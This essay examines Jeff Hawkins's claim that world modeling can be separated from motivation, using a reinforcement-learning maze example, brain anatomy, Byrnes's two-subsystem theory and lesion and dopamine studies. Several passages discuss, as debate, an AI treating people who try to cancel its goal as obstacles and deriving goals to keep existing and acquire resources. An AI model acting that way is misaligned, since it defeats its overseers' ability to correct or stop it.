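# Can world modeling be separated from motivation in learning systems?

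## The claim that a model of the world has no goals

World modeling is learning how one's surroundings work: where things are, what tends to follow what, and what one's actions will lead to. Motivation is whatever makes a system act for some outcomes and against others. Animals have both, and so do some machines. Whether the two can be separated matters to neuroscientists, who want to know how brains divide up these functions. It also matters to anyone building intelligent machines, because living with a machine that had a great deal of knowledge but no motivation would be very different from living with one that had both.

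In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to neuroscience, argues that world modeling can be cleanly separated from motivation. He says the part of the brain responsible for intelligence learns a model of the world but has no goals, and that a machine that worked the same way would have none unless someone added them.

### Hawkins's argument

The argument starts from Jeff Hawkins's definition of intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he explained this with a bottle of water. He had never picked up that particular bottle, but he knew that if he twisted the blue cap, it would make a small noise, turn and come off. He knew this because he had learned a model of what things look like, where they are relative to each other and how they behave. In his view, the more sophisticated the model, the smarter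 its owner.

Hawkins places this model in the neocortex (cortex for short), the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he says makes up about three quarters of the human brain. Its circuitry looks much the same everywhere, and he infers from this that a single learning procedure, repeated across about 150,000 small columns of cells, handles everything from vision to language.

Hawkins attributes hunger, fear and the wish to go on living to evolution and places them in the "old brain", his name for everything outside the neocortex (many anatomists dislike the label). On the podcast he mentioned the hummingbird in his backyard, which cares about its offspring without being especially smart. This example suggests that caring doesn't take much intelligence, but it doesn't establish his claim that intelligence doesn't by itself produce caring. That can't be observed directly in a healthy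 animal, since every animal with a cortex also has the rest of a brain.

He compares the neocortex to a map, which "has no motivations on its own". People can use a map to do good or ill, but the map will never develop an ambition to go somewhere. Likewise, he holds, the neocortex can work out two routes to food, as it does in an exchange he imagines between the two parts of the brain, but the urge to eat comes from outside it. If we built a machine that copied the cortex, he argues, it would have no desires, and we would "have to go out of our way to design in motivations".

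Hawkins concludes from this that intelligent machines do not threaten human survival of their own accord, though he accepts that AI is a dangerous technology and that people will misuse it. He rejects the scenario in which people give a machine a goal, then try to call it off, and the machine treats them as an obstacle. He argues that this would take two improbable things: a machine that accepts its first request and ignores every later one, which no one would have reason to build, and a machine with enough control over the world's resources to defeat all efforts to stop it. He fears self-replication instead, as in an engineered virus, which does not require intelligence.

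On the podcast, Hawkins called a model on its own inert and said that a working system also needs a body (physical or virtual), some goals, and safeguards like the automatic brakes in his car. He expects designers to supply these and to know what they supplied, so he isn't predicting that machines will lack goals.

Hawkins is very sure of this. When the host, Lex Fridman, asked about his intuition, Hawkins rejected the word. He said he understands the mechanism well enough to know what it can't do, much as a computer designer knows that a computer will never add a register (a small slot of working memory) to its own processor. This comparison assumes that a goal is like a register, which is the point in dispute. Adding a register means changing the hardware, but a computer can take on new software without such a change, and a learning system might be able to pick up a goal by learning. Fridman's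 counterexample was the recommender system, whose basic workings engineers understood but whose effects on millions of users they could not foresee. Hawkins replied that an unforeseen use is different from an impossible change, which is right, but it doesn't settle which of the two a new goal would be.

### A maze with two sets of rewards

The claim is easier to examine in a case small enough to calculate. In one such case, a robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze. It can wait there or go forward to the junction, where it can turn left to food or right to water. Either turn ends the trial.

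In reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn to act for reward, the robot's *world model* is a learned representation that predicts what follows from a situation and, usually, from an action taken in it. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and even systems that produce actions among the things called world models. A *reward* is a signal that scores what is happening now and drives learning or choice. *Value* is the total future reward expected from a situation or an option. Lecture slides from the engineering college Rose-Hulman (2020) illustrate the difference with chess, where a move may bring an immediate reward but a player considers the overall strength of the position.

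A *drive* is a built-in source of reward or urgency, such as hunger or thirst. In the maze, it determines which arm is more rewarding. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system represents and selects its actions to bring about, such as being at the food. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, such as "forward, then left".

The Bellman equation connects these pieces. In the form that appears in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), the value of taking action a in situation s is:

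q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and v(s′) is the value of the best action available there. The factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over every situation the action might lead to, but in this maze each action has one certain result, so the sum has only one term. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that value is a sum over a possibly endless future but can be calculated from one-step models of transitions and rewards alone. The equation expresses the map argument mathematically, because the map, p, and the wanting, r, enter it as separate terms.

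In this example, γ is 0.9. A hungry robot gets a reward of 10 for turning left to the food, 2 for turning right to the water, and 0 for going forward or waiting. A thirsty robot gets 2 for the food and 10 for the water, with the other rewards unchanged. Working backwards for the hungry robot, the junction is worth 10, the larger of the two rewards available there. Going forward from the start is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting leaves the robot at the start and delays that 9 by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The hungry robot therefore goes forward and turns left.

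| Action | Where it leads | Value if hungry | Value if thirsty | Value with no rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: wait | Start | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Start: go forward | Junction | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Junction: turn left | Food, trial ends | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Junction: turn right | Water, trial ends | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The second column is the world model, and all three robots share it. Changing the rewards sends the robot down the opposite arm without changing any entry in the model. Setting every reward to zero makes every action tie. The third robot still has a perfect map and can predict where any turn leads, but nothing in the equation favours one turn over another, or moving at all.

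Hawkins is right so far, and his view is close to standard usage. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative. The model approximates how the world changes, and the planner chooses actions to optimise an objective. Different planners can use the same model. But Chu and colleagues separate the two roles by definition, and they add that systems which learn to act with a model typically train the model and the policy together. The two roles may or may not correspond to separate parts of a trained network or a brain.

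The table also reveals a problem for the conclusion about risk. The hungry robot and the thirsty robot have opposite goals, but both go forward because the junction is worth 10 to each, even though nobody put a reward there. This is a small example of an objection that Calum Chace's review of the book takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a machine with no goals would be rather pointless, and that a machine with any goal will derive subordinate ones, notably to continue existing and to acquire resources. Hawkins already grants that useful machines need goals. The derived goals only appear once there is a reward in the table, so they don't refute the map argument. They do weaken the step from that argument to safety, since designers who deliberately add one motivation can get several others that they never wrote down.

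### Three claims in one

The maze example is built to have three properties: the map and the rewards are stored in separate tables, the map can be filled in without any rewards, and the robot has no preferences when there are no rewards. In a real learning system, any one of these could fail while the others hold. For example, a brain might store knowledge and value in different places and still need reward to learn, while a neural network might learn from prediction alone but store everything it learned in one shared set of connections.

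**Separate storage** is the claim that knowledge and value are in different parts of the system. Many learners don't work this way. Model-free algorithms learn from experience without building a model of the environment, and some of them store only action values, the 10s and 2s in the table. A 10 next to "turn left" combines where left leads with how much food is worth, and you can't recover either from the number alone. If someone feeds such a robot until it is full, it will keep turning left until enough unrewarding trips have lowered the number. The robot with two tables only has to change its reward entry and recalculate. Even a system with a model may not keep it free of value, since a learned model can predict rewards along with observations, as Zhu notes.

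Finding value and knowledge in the same tissue would be evidence against separate storage in the brain. The evidence would be strongest if researchers could not disturb one without disturbing the other. Detecting a value signal in the cortex is weaker evidence, because the cortex might be receiving that signal from somewhere else.

**Separate learning** is the claim that a system can learn a good world model without value signals. A robot moving at random would quickly fill in all four rows of the maze. The claim would be undermined if a learner without reward ended up with a worse model however much it experienced, or needed far more experience to get an equally good one. Much depends on what "good" means. Chu and colleagues point out that experience gathered by an agent makes a model more accurate in the regions that matter for its decisions. A learner without reward might be just as accurate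 on average but less accurate where a choice depends on the model.

**No goals from prediction alone** is the claim that predictive learning, which trains a system only to predict data, does not lead the system to pursue outcomes. A planner whose reward table contains only zeros has no preferences, but this does not prove the claim. A calculation on a finished table cannot show whether predictive learning leaves a system without preferences.

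A counterexample would be a system that learned only to predict but then chose its actions to bring about a particular outcome. Repeating the same action every time would not be enough to show this. Suppose a robot always drives down the left arm of a maze, which leads to food, and someone blocks that arm and opens a new passage to the food from behind. Taking the new passage would be some evidence that the robot has a goal, while continuing to drive into the barrier would suggest a habit.

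Hawkins's conclusion about risk depends mostly on this last claim, but much of his case for it comes from anatomy, which bears on whether the brain stores knowledge and value separately. If prediction can produce goals, keeping the cortex apart from the old brain offers no protection. If it can't, a pure predictor has no goals, even if brains mix knowledge and value thoroughly.

### What the maze leaves out

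The robot had its map from the beginning, but real learners build theirs from experience, and something has to determine which experience they get. Hawkins himself insists that learning depends on experience, and said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one learns a house by walking from room to room and opening doors. Something has to select the next door before there is a map to consult, and a model that is inert on its own can't do it. The selection could come from outside, or from a rule that ignores food and water, such as heading for wherever predictions have been worst. It is an open question whether such a rule already counts as a motivation, and the map analogy doesn't help answer it, because people do the surveying for a paper map.

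Suppose the robot learns from a log of a hungry rat's trips through the same maze. The rat went left nearly every time, so the log has hundreds of visits to the food and only a few to the water. A model trained on this log contains no rewards, but it is detailed about the left arm and vague about the right because the rat was hungry. Machines commonly learn from data like this. The trajectories that Zhu describes as training data come from somebody's policy, such as that of a human demonstrator or a person operating a robot by remote control.

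The log also records the rat's choices. Zhu explains that the same trajectories can train a model to predict either what happens next or which action comes next, and that a predictor of actions is a policy. Given the junction, it outputs "left". If that output controls the wheels, the robot drives to the food, although the machine contains no reward table. The blocked arm would then test whether the robot had acquired the rat's goal or only its habit.

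The other omission is how the robot breaks ties. When every action scores zero, the Bellman equation doesn't pick one, but the robot will still do something, even if it only waits. If it chooses at random, it wanders. If it takes the first action on its list and the list begins with "wait", it stays at the start forever, like the unmotivated construction robots that Hawkins imagines lying idle on Mars. If the list begins with "go forward" and "turn left", the robot goes to the food on every trial, and anyone watching would think it was hungry.

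A small penalty is also enough to break a tie. The Rose-Hulman slides include a grid world with a penalty of 0.04 for every step. With that penalty and no other rewards in the maze, going forward is worth −0.076 and waiting is worth −0.108, so the robot takes the shortest route to the end of either arm. A designer might think of the penalty as just a way to keep trials short, but it also gives the robot a reason to leave.

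## Comparative anatomy: is there an old brain that wants and a new brain that knows?

Hawkins's names for the two parts of the brain imply that the part that wants evolved before the part that knows. Specialists in brain evolution reject that history. The division could still be right, since two organs can do different jobs whichever came first. Anatomy bears mostly on the claim that motivation and knowledge are stored separately, and whether it supports that claim depends a great deal on where one draws the boundary between the two parts.

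### Three brains, then two

The idea of an old brain goes back to Paul MacLean, an American physician and neuroscientist. In the 1960s he proposed that humans have a "triune brain", made of three brains that evolved one after another. In his model, the first was a reptilian brain that ran the instincts and consisted mainly of the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the forebrain that include the striatum. Next came the limbic system, which handled emotion and included the hippocampus, the amygdala and the hypothalamus. The neocortex came last and did the reasoning. The astronomer Carl Sagan brought the model to a mass audience, and McGill University's *you do not have lizard brain* partly blames him for the popular belief in a lizard brain.

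Hawkins keeps the order in which MacLean thought the parts of the brain evolved, but he merges the two older parts and separates knowing from wanting, which MacLean did not do. MacLean thought of his three parts as three minds. In a passage quoted in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, he compared them to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. His reptilian brain knows things as well as wanting them, and nothing in his scheme rules out wants in the neocortex.

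Hawkins isn't consistent about whether the neocortex has goals. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, compares two passages from Hawkins's book. In one, the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values. In the other, "we" are that model, trapped in a body that an ignorant old brain largely controls, and we imagine a better future that the old brain could ruin. But a model with no goals can't prefer one future to another. If the first passage is right, the wish for a better future must come from outside the neocortex, just as hunger does. Byrnes accepts this, and thinks every motivation, including the wish to unravel the secrets of the universe, ultimately comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

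### What the critics of the triune brain showed

Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, argue against a belief that they find throughout introductory psychology textbooks. According to this belief, evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones, and the newer structures gave animals more complex psychological functions, more flexible behaviour and language. Cesario and colleagues report that neurobiologists discredited both ideas long ago, and that researchers who study the evolution of nervous systems unanimously reject them.

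The parts of MacLean's reptilian brain are older than reptiles. Reptiles have the same major brain divisions as mammals, as Font (2025) explains in *Reptiles*, and the common ancestor of all living vertebrates already had all three of MacLean's layers in some form. Even the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours very early, has basal ganglia, a thalamus, a cerebellum and a pallium, the region at the top of the forebrain. According to *Five Breakthroughs*, these parts connect in much the same way across living vertebrates. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes that the earliest jawed fish had basal ganglia too.

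In mammals, the pallium develops into the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The neocortex is therefore the mammalian version of something other vertebrates also have. Biologists call parts homologous when they descend from the same part in a common ancestor. *Refocusing neuroscience* gives the example of the human arm and the bird's wing, which are homologous despite great differences in detailed structure and function. Adult brains have diverged so far that researchers often compare embryos, which resemble each other more.

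The pallium differs considerably between vertebrate groups. The mammalian neocortex has six layers of cells, while the corresponding area in reptiles has three. Birds mostly have clusters of cells instead of layers, and fish and amphibians have simpler arrangements, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes. Until recently, most researchers traced the neocortex to a reptile-like ancestor of about 300 million years ago and believed that the pallium of fish and amphibians dealt mainly with smell. Newer studies of the pallium's wiring, sensory and motor maps, and function trace the ancestry back to the first vertebrates, according to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*. Byrnes dates the first vertebrates to half a billion years ago.

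Specialists still disagree about which parts of the pallium correspond across species. Its divisions share a basic plan in early embryos, but *From sauropsids to mammals and back* lists gene activity, layering and wiring among the features that later diverge. *New perspective on the regionalization of the anterior forebrain in Osteichthyes* more radically suggests that any part of the pallium might be able to evolve neocortex-like properties, because the areas that receive neocortex-like input from the thalamus are in different parts of the pallium in different species. This dispute doesn't help MacLean, because both sides start from an existing pallium.

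The evidence also goes against the second half of the belief, about complex behaviour. Font lists reptiles that solve problems, follow another animal's gaze, learn from each other and care for their young over long periods. In many older experiments, researchers underrated reptiles because they ignored simple factors like body temperature. Reptile brains are small, but not as small as the textbooks said. A bird's brain is usually said to be ten times the size of a similar-sized reptile's. Font and his colleagues recalculated the ratio as 6.5 by weight and 5.4 by volume.

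New Caledonian crows make tools without a six-layered cortex. This suggests that the repeating neocortical circuit to which Hawkins attributes intelligence is at most one way to build a flexible world model. Their toolmaking doesn't show whether a system with such a model must also have wants.

### The same age, different jobs

The critique rules out the evolutionary history implied by Hawkins's labels, "old brain" and "new brain." It also rules out defending his conclusion on the grounds that the neocortex is too recent for evolution to have built any drives into it. If the pallium is as old as the vertebrates, evolution has had half a billion years to put drives there. Finding out whether it did requires studying what the tissue does.

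Comparative anatomy also contradicts the picture of a cortex that works alone. The pallium evolved alongside the basal ganglia, thalamus and hypothalamus, and in constant contact with them. No known vertebrate has run on a pallium alone, so there is no natural example of the goal-free cortex that Hawkins describes, but this doesn't prove that an engineer couldn't build one.

None of this rules out a division of labour between brain regions. Every vertebrate inherited a liver and kidneys from a common ancestor, and the two organs do different jobs. Cesario and colleagues are right that brain evolution gives no support to the traditional picture of reason at war with animal passion. But one region could still supply rewards while another learns to predict, without the two being in conflict.

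The label "old" is partly accurate. *Five Breakthroughs* says that before the first vertebrates, brains probably had counterparts of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain but no pallium. If so, some of the regions that drive hunger and thirst predate the cortex. But the striatum and cerebellum, which Hawkins also counts as old, seem to have appeared at about the same time as the pallium. Insects also have a learning centre, the mushroom body, that resembles the pallium and basal ganglia. Byrnes suspects that it shares an origin with the cortex. That would mean the last common ancestor of flies and humans, some 700 million years ago, already had a learning region, which would leave little support for the idea that wanting came first.

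### Sorting the brain by what it learns

Byrnes revises the two-part model of the brain by grouping regions according to whether they learn from scratch, instead of by evolutionary age. A region learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal until experience has shaped it. These regions form the *Learning Subsystem*, which is more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*. It has built-in reactions and sends the learning regions their rewards and other training signals.

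The new line runs through the middle of Hawkins's old brain:

| Structure | Triune brain | Old and new brain | Learning and Steering Subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Neomammalian | New | Learning |
| Hippocampus | Limbic | Old | Learning |
| Amygdala | Limbic | Old | Learning |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Old | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Old | Steering |
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Old | Steering |

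Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires. Both consist of specific rules that have to be written one by one. One of the brain's rules is "when cold, get goosebumps", and another might be "when short of food, start rewarding the cortex for finding some". On this account, a squirrel and a human can have similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards social status. Byrnes admits that this example is oversimplified.

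The Steering Subsystem also needs its own senses. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a swooping bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have used the visual cortex for this. If the visual cortex learns its patterns during life, the genome doesn't determine which cortical neurons will represent birds, so it can't wire those neurons to the escape circuit. For the same reason, the brainstem has no access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce unless some further mechanism provides it.

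Byrnes's theory is better than Hawkins's, but it supports a weaker conclusion. The Learning Subsystem does reinforcement learning, so it can learn what brings reward as well as what happens. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals like getting out of debt, which need both an innate drive and a learned concept. In terms of the robot's maze, the Steering Subsystem supplies the rewards, r. The Learning Subsystem holds the map, p, and may also hold the action values, q, that combine the two. Byrnes separates the source of reward from everything the brain learns, so learned values could be in the same subsystem as learned facts. Only recordings and interventions can show where the learned values are.

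Byrnes also doesn't think the learning part would learn well on its own. He expects any generally intelligent system to need an innate curiosity drive, at least early on. Curiosity alone may not be enough, because a purely curious learner might spend eternity finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have a brainstem mechanism that draws their attention to faces, and he expects machines to need something similar. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that presents Byrnes's theory to general readers, also proposes that evolution built many specific training objectives for different parts of the cortex. Both ideas count against the strongest form of separate learning, but neither is experimental evidence.

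Byrnes reaches the opposite conclusion from Hawkins about risk. He argues that nobody plans to build only a cortex, so the safety of the whole machine depends on the steering part, and he thinks Hawkins gives little thought to how that part is designed.

Byrnes also argues from size that flexible intelligence needs a greatly enlarged Learning Subsystem. The telencephalon, which consists largely of the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The parrot figure fits his argument, but six kinds of animal are a small sample. Font warns that correlations between cognition and brain size or neuron number are noisy, and weaken as researchers compare more distantly related animals.

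### Does the cortex start with nothing?

The whole scheme depends on the idea of learning from scratch. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes explains the idea by comparing the newborn cortex to a neural network with random connection strengths. The network has a designed architecture and a learning rule, so it isn't a blank slate, but its first outputs are noise. Byrnes doesn't count every circuit that changes with experience as learning from scratch. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it wins several fights in a row, but the circuit works more like a counter in a video game than like a network in training.

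Part of Byrnes's evidence comes from newborns. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and acquires it gradually over the first year and beyond. If they are right, the brainstem probably controls whatever useful things a newborn does. Byrnes is careful about this literature because he has seen two respected books treat it as settled that newborns imitate a stuck-out tongue, which is still disputed.

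Like Hawkins, Byrnes argues that since similar circuitry throughout the cortex does such different jobs, the differences presumably come from what each area has learned. He also points to granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and many areas of the neocortex have them too. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection, so Byrnes thinks the fine wiring is random and downstream regions have to learn what the mixtures mean. This argument is more convincing for the cerebellum than for the neocortex, which has fewer granule cells and wiring that looks more orderly.

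He says, though, that most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years while trying to explain other facts about the brain, and repeatedly finding explanations that satisfy him. That is a reason for him to keep using it, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else, because a resourceful theorist can find satisfying explanations under more than one set of assumptions.

Byrnes says evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the hypothesis outright, because they think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. A commenter on his post raises a more specific objection. In animals whose eyelids experimenters had sewn shut, neurons in the visual cortex still responded selectively to edges at particular angles, inputs from the two eyes were already sorted, and the map of the retina was in place. Edges have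 been around for as long as eyes have, so the commenter sees no reason why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start on them.

Byrnes replied by asking whether this held without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open. He thinks these could act as practice data for the cortex. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex substantially, and that mice with poorly coordinated waves fail to track moving stripes. That result fits Byrnes's hypothesis, since it suggests that the cortex needs activity to organise itself, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. If the genome produces the practice data, an animal can be born with knowledge that its cortex learned, which is hard to distinguish from knowledge that the genome wired in directly. The commenter also raised this difficulty by asking when a brain counts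 as "initialized", given that wiring and refinement happen at the same time.

This objection matters less to the question of motivation than it first seems to. Orientation-selective neurons have an inborn preference for edges at a certain angle only in the technical sense. They give an animal knowledge about what the world contains, but don't make it want anything more. To undermine the division of labour, someone would have to find an innate *drive* in the cortex, such as a circuit that makes certain outcomes rewarding before any learning.

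### What a count of cell types can show

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) approaches the division by comparing the variety of neuron types across the brain. In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes active in them. The atlases showed the greatest variety deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum (another part of the basal ganglia). Many neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, where one earlier estimate put the number of types as high as 1,000. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum have far more neurons, but largely the same types recur from one area to the next.

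Chen and Macosko describe the contrast with power laws, in which the number of types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. They find a low exponent in the learning regions and one above 1 in the steering regions. As an illustration with invented exponents, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about twice as many types if the exponent were 0.3, and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2.

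Their explanation is that a learning region grows by copying a general-purpose unit, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, while a steering region grows by adding special-purpose circuits. Swallowing, for example, requires an animal to work dozens of muscles in the right order while monitoring its breathing, mouth and stomach, and learning this by trial and error would be too dangerous. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe.

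The counts fit Byrnes's division well, but Chen and Macosko did not arrive at that division independently. They credit him with inspiring the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. The teams that built the atlases did not collect the data to test his theory, though, and the pattern in the data needs some explanation.

The thalamus fits less well. It is one of the most diverse regions, yet Chen and Macosko assign it to neither subsystem, and Byrnes says that one of its main functions is to be part of the cortex's own learning algorithm. The pallidum is also hard to classify. Chen and Macosko place it in the Steering Subsystem, while Byrnes, who once counted it as a learning region, now thinks that some of it belongs with the brainstem and the rest could belong to either subsystem. A good match between a theory's borders and the data is weaker evidence for the theory when the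 borders shift like this.

The bigger problem is that varied cell types are a sign of special-purpose circuitry, which may have nothing to do with motivation. The retina, by Chen and Macosko's own account, has dozens of distinct cell types in precise, stereotyped circuits, and it processes images. Swallowing is a motor program that a body could carry out without wanting anything. The stimulation experiments are much better evidence that drives begin in these deep regions, because they changed what the animals were driven to do.

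A short list of cell types in the cortex also does not show what those cells store. Chen and Macosko hold that the same kinds of cortical cell can come to handle faces or music, depending on their inputs. By the same reasoning, they could come to represent the value of a meal, and the atlas would look the same.

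## Taking the parts apart: brain damage and isolated cortical tissue

We can test whether the cortex stores values as well as facts by looking at what an animal can still do when part of its brain is missing or disconnected from the rest. This is more direct than listing cell types, which can't answer the question. If Hawkins is right, an animal without a cortex should still want things but be bad at getting them, and a cortex without an old brain should contain a lot of knowledge but produce no behavior.

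A single case of damage supports only a narrow conclusion. If a rat still gets hungry after losing its cortex, then hunger doesn't need the cortex, but the cortex might have produced other wants that were lost with it. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place removes wanting and spares knowledge, while damage in another place does the reverse.

### Animals without a cortex

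In the 1970s, a Swedish team removed the cerebral cortex from both sides of the brain in newborn kittens and watched them grow up. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately, and the females showed adequate sexual behaviour and maternal care. The cats used sight and touch to deal with the space around them, and two learned to use visual cues to choose between the arms of a T-shaped maze.

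So these cats had motives and some knowledge, though how much they knew is less clear. A cat could pass the maze test by attaching a high value to one visual cue, like the 10 next to "turn left" in the robot's table, without any model of where the arms lead. The cats were also operated on as newborns, when the brain may reorganise after an operation, so their subcortical structures could be doing more than those of an ordinary cat.

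According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, rats that have lost nearly all of their neocortex still keep a daily rhythm of sleep and activity, and they still feed, groom, swim and fight. Rats missing more than 95% of it still mate. But the rats often do these things at the wrong time or in the wrong place, which the review attributes to context no longer controlling their behavior. It says that spatial and contextual learning needs the cortex, while subcortical circuits can manage simple associations between a cue and a response. This is roughly what Hawkins would predict.

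Feeding and grooming might be little more than reflexes, so salt appetite is a better test of whether a drive survives without a neocortex. Wolf, Dicara and Braun (1970), in *Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, made rats short of sodium or gave them hormones of the kind that regulate the body's salt. Rats without a neocortex responded by drinking more salt solution, as did rats that had lost only the sensory cortex, including the taste area. A simple reflex would respond to salt the same way every time, but these rats drank more of it when their bodies signalled a need, which is how a drive works.

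Some learning for reward also survives. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment in which Oakley removed 98.8% of the neocortex from a group of rats and trained them to run through a two-choice apparatus for food. In the preliminary training, when the two doors looked the same, they needed no more trials than normal rats. At this stage the rats had to learn that running led to food, but they didn't have to tell the doors apart.

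The damage that best fits Hawkins's description is to the hippocampus, which he counts as part of the old brain. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, removing only the hippocampus does little harm to a rat's innate behaviour but stops it from learning new tasks. Such a rat still has wants but can't add to what it knows. This fits Byrnes's division, which groups the hippocampus with the cortex among the regions that learn, better than it fits a division between old brain and new brain. It also means that an animal without a neocortex still has a learning system. It may have a hippocampus, a striatum and an amygdala, and any of these could hold what the cats and rats learned.

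These studies are good evidence that hunger, salt appetite, sex and parental care don't depend on the cortex. They are much weaker evidence about whether the cortex has motives of its own. Eating is easy to observe, but a rat that had lost a subtler preference would be hard to distinguish from one that had forgotten how to act on it.

### Children born without most of the cortex

The nearest human equivalent is hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which a child is born with the cerebral hemispheres completely or almost completely absent. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014) explain in *Hydranencephaly* that a sac of fluid replaces the hemispheres and that the midbrain is usually intact. The outlook is poor, and they considered it notable that their patient was still alive at 36 months.

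In a 2007 paper that *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes at length, the neuroscientist Björn Merker reviewed what these children can do. He found only one published study that assessed such children in near-ideal conditions. In it, Shewmon and colleagues studied four children and judged all of them to be conscious. Merker then joined an internet group for parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of their emails and saved about 1,200 that he found informative. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of video. He agreed with Shewmon and colleagues that the children were awake and responsive to their surroundings.

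The evidence is weak by the standards of an experiment. Merker kept fewer than 5% of the emails, the parents who wrote them were not neutral observers, and there was no comparison group. "Almost completely absent" also means that some cortex may have survived. But people who live with a child may notice responses that a doctor would miss in a short examination.

Most of the argument about these children concerns consciousness. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* calls Merker's case for feelings without a cortex overreaching and cites a consensus that human experience requires the cortex. Motivation requires less than consciousness, since a system can prefer one outcome to another whether or not it feels anything. The most relevant evidence is a report in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, taken from a philosophical paper by Smith, that the children respond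 with different emotions to their main caregiver and to strangers. If so, they have preferences and have learned to tell their caregiver from strangers. It would be very hard to find out whether they also have goals, because a goal has to guide actions and the same article describes the children as unable to move.

### Knowing where the food is and not going

Evidence for the other half of the dissociation comes from animals and people who have a cortex but have lost something that normally drives it. Much of this evidence involves dopamine, a chemical that midbrain cells release into the striatum and parts of the frontal cortex. Many of these cells fire bursts when events turn out better than expected and pause when they turn out worse. This signal is called the *dopamine prediction error*, and many neuroscientists think the brain learns values from it.

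Mice that can't make dopamine will starve beside food. They might do this because they don't want the food, because they don't enjoy it, or because they never learn where it is. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes a 2005 experiment in which Robinson and colleagues separated these explanations. They put dopamine-deficient mice in a T-maze containing food. Just before training, some of the mice got caffeine, which makes them active without acting through dopamine. On a later day, the experimenters gave the mice L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine. The mice trained on caffeine now showed that they knew where the food was, although their brains had no dopamine when they learned it. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or to learn about them.

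This is strong evidence that knowing can be separated from wanting. The mice learned without the dopamine that would have made them act on their knowledge, and the experimenters added it afterwards. But the mice found food in the maze and, according to Robinson and colleagues, liked it, so their learning still involved reward. The map analogy also leaves out the caffeine, which prompted them to explore.

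Other experiments suggest that dopamine matters more for learning than the caffeine result implies. *Adaptor protein-3 produces synaptic vesicles that release phasic dopamine* describes mice with a genetic change in their dopamine neurons that impairs dopamine release during bursts. These mice were slower than normal mice to learn a T-maze in which the food was always in the same arm. They were also much slower when the food moved at random between the arms and a visual cue marked its position. Earlier work had found that learning these tasks depended on burst release. It isn't obvious how to reconcile these findings with the caffeine result. Caffeine may have made up for more than the animals' stillness, or distorted bursts may be worse for learning than no bursts at all. Either way, the mice with impaired bursts did eventually learn, which suggests that a learner without a good value signal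 can reach the same knowledge but needs more experience.

### People who act only when asked

Damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain can leave a person awake and able to move, but with almost no initiative. The neurologist Dominique Laplane called this condition "loss of psychic self-activation". According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, patients hardly move or speak of their own accord, lose interest in what used to motivate them, and describe a "mental emptiness" when left alone. Prompting from another person temporarily reverses all these symptoms. Many patients also have trouble with planning and similar skills, but some have no cognitive impairment. The lack of initiative tends to last for years and worsens in some patients.

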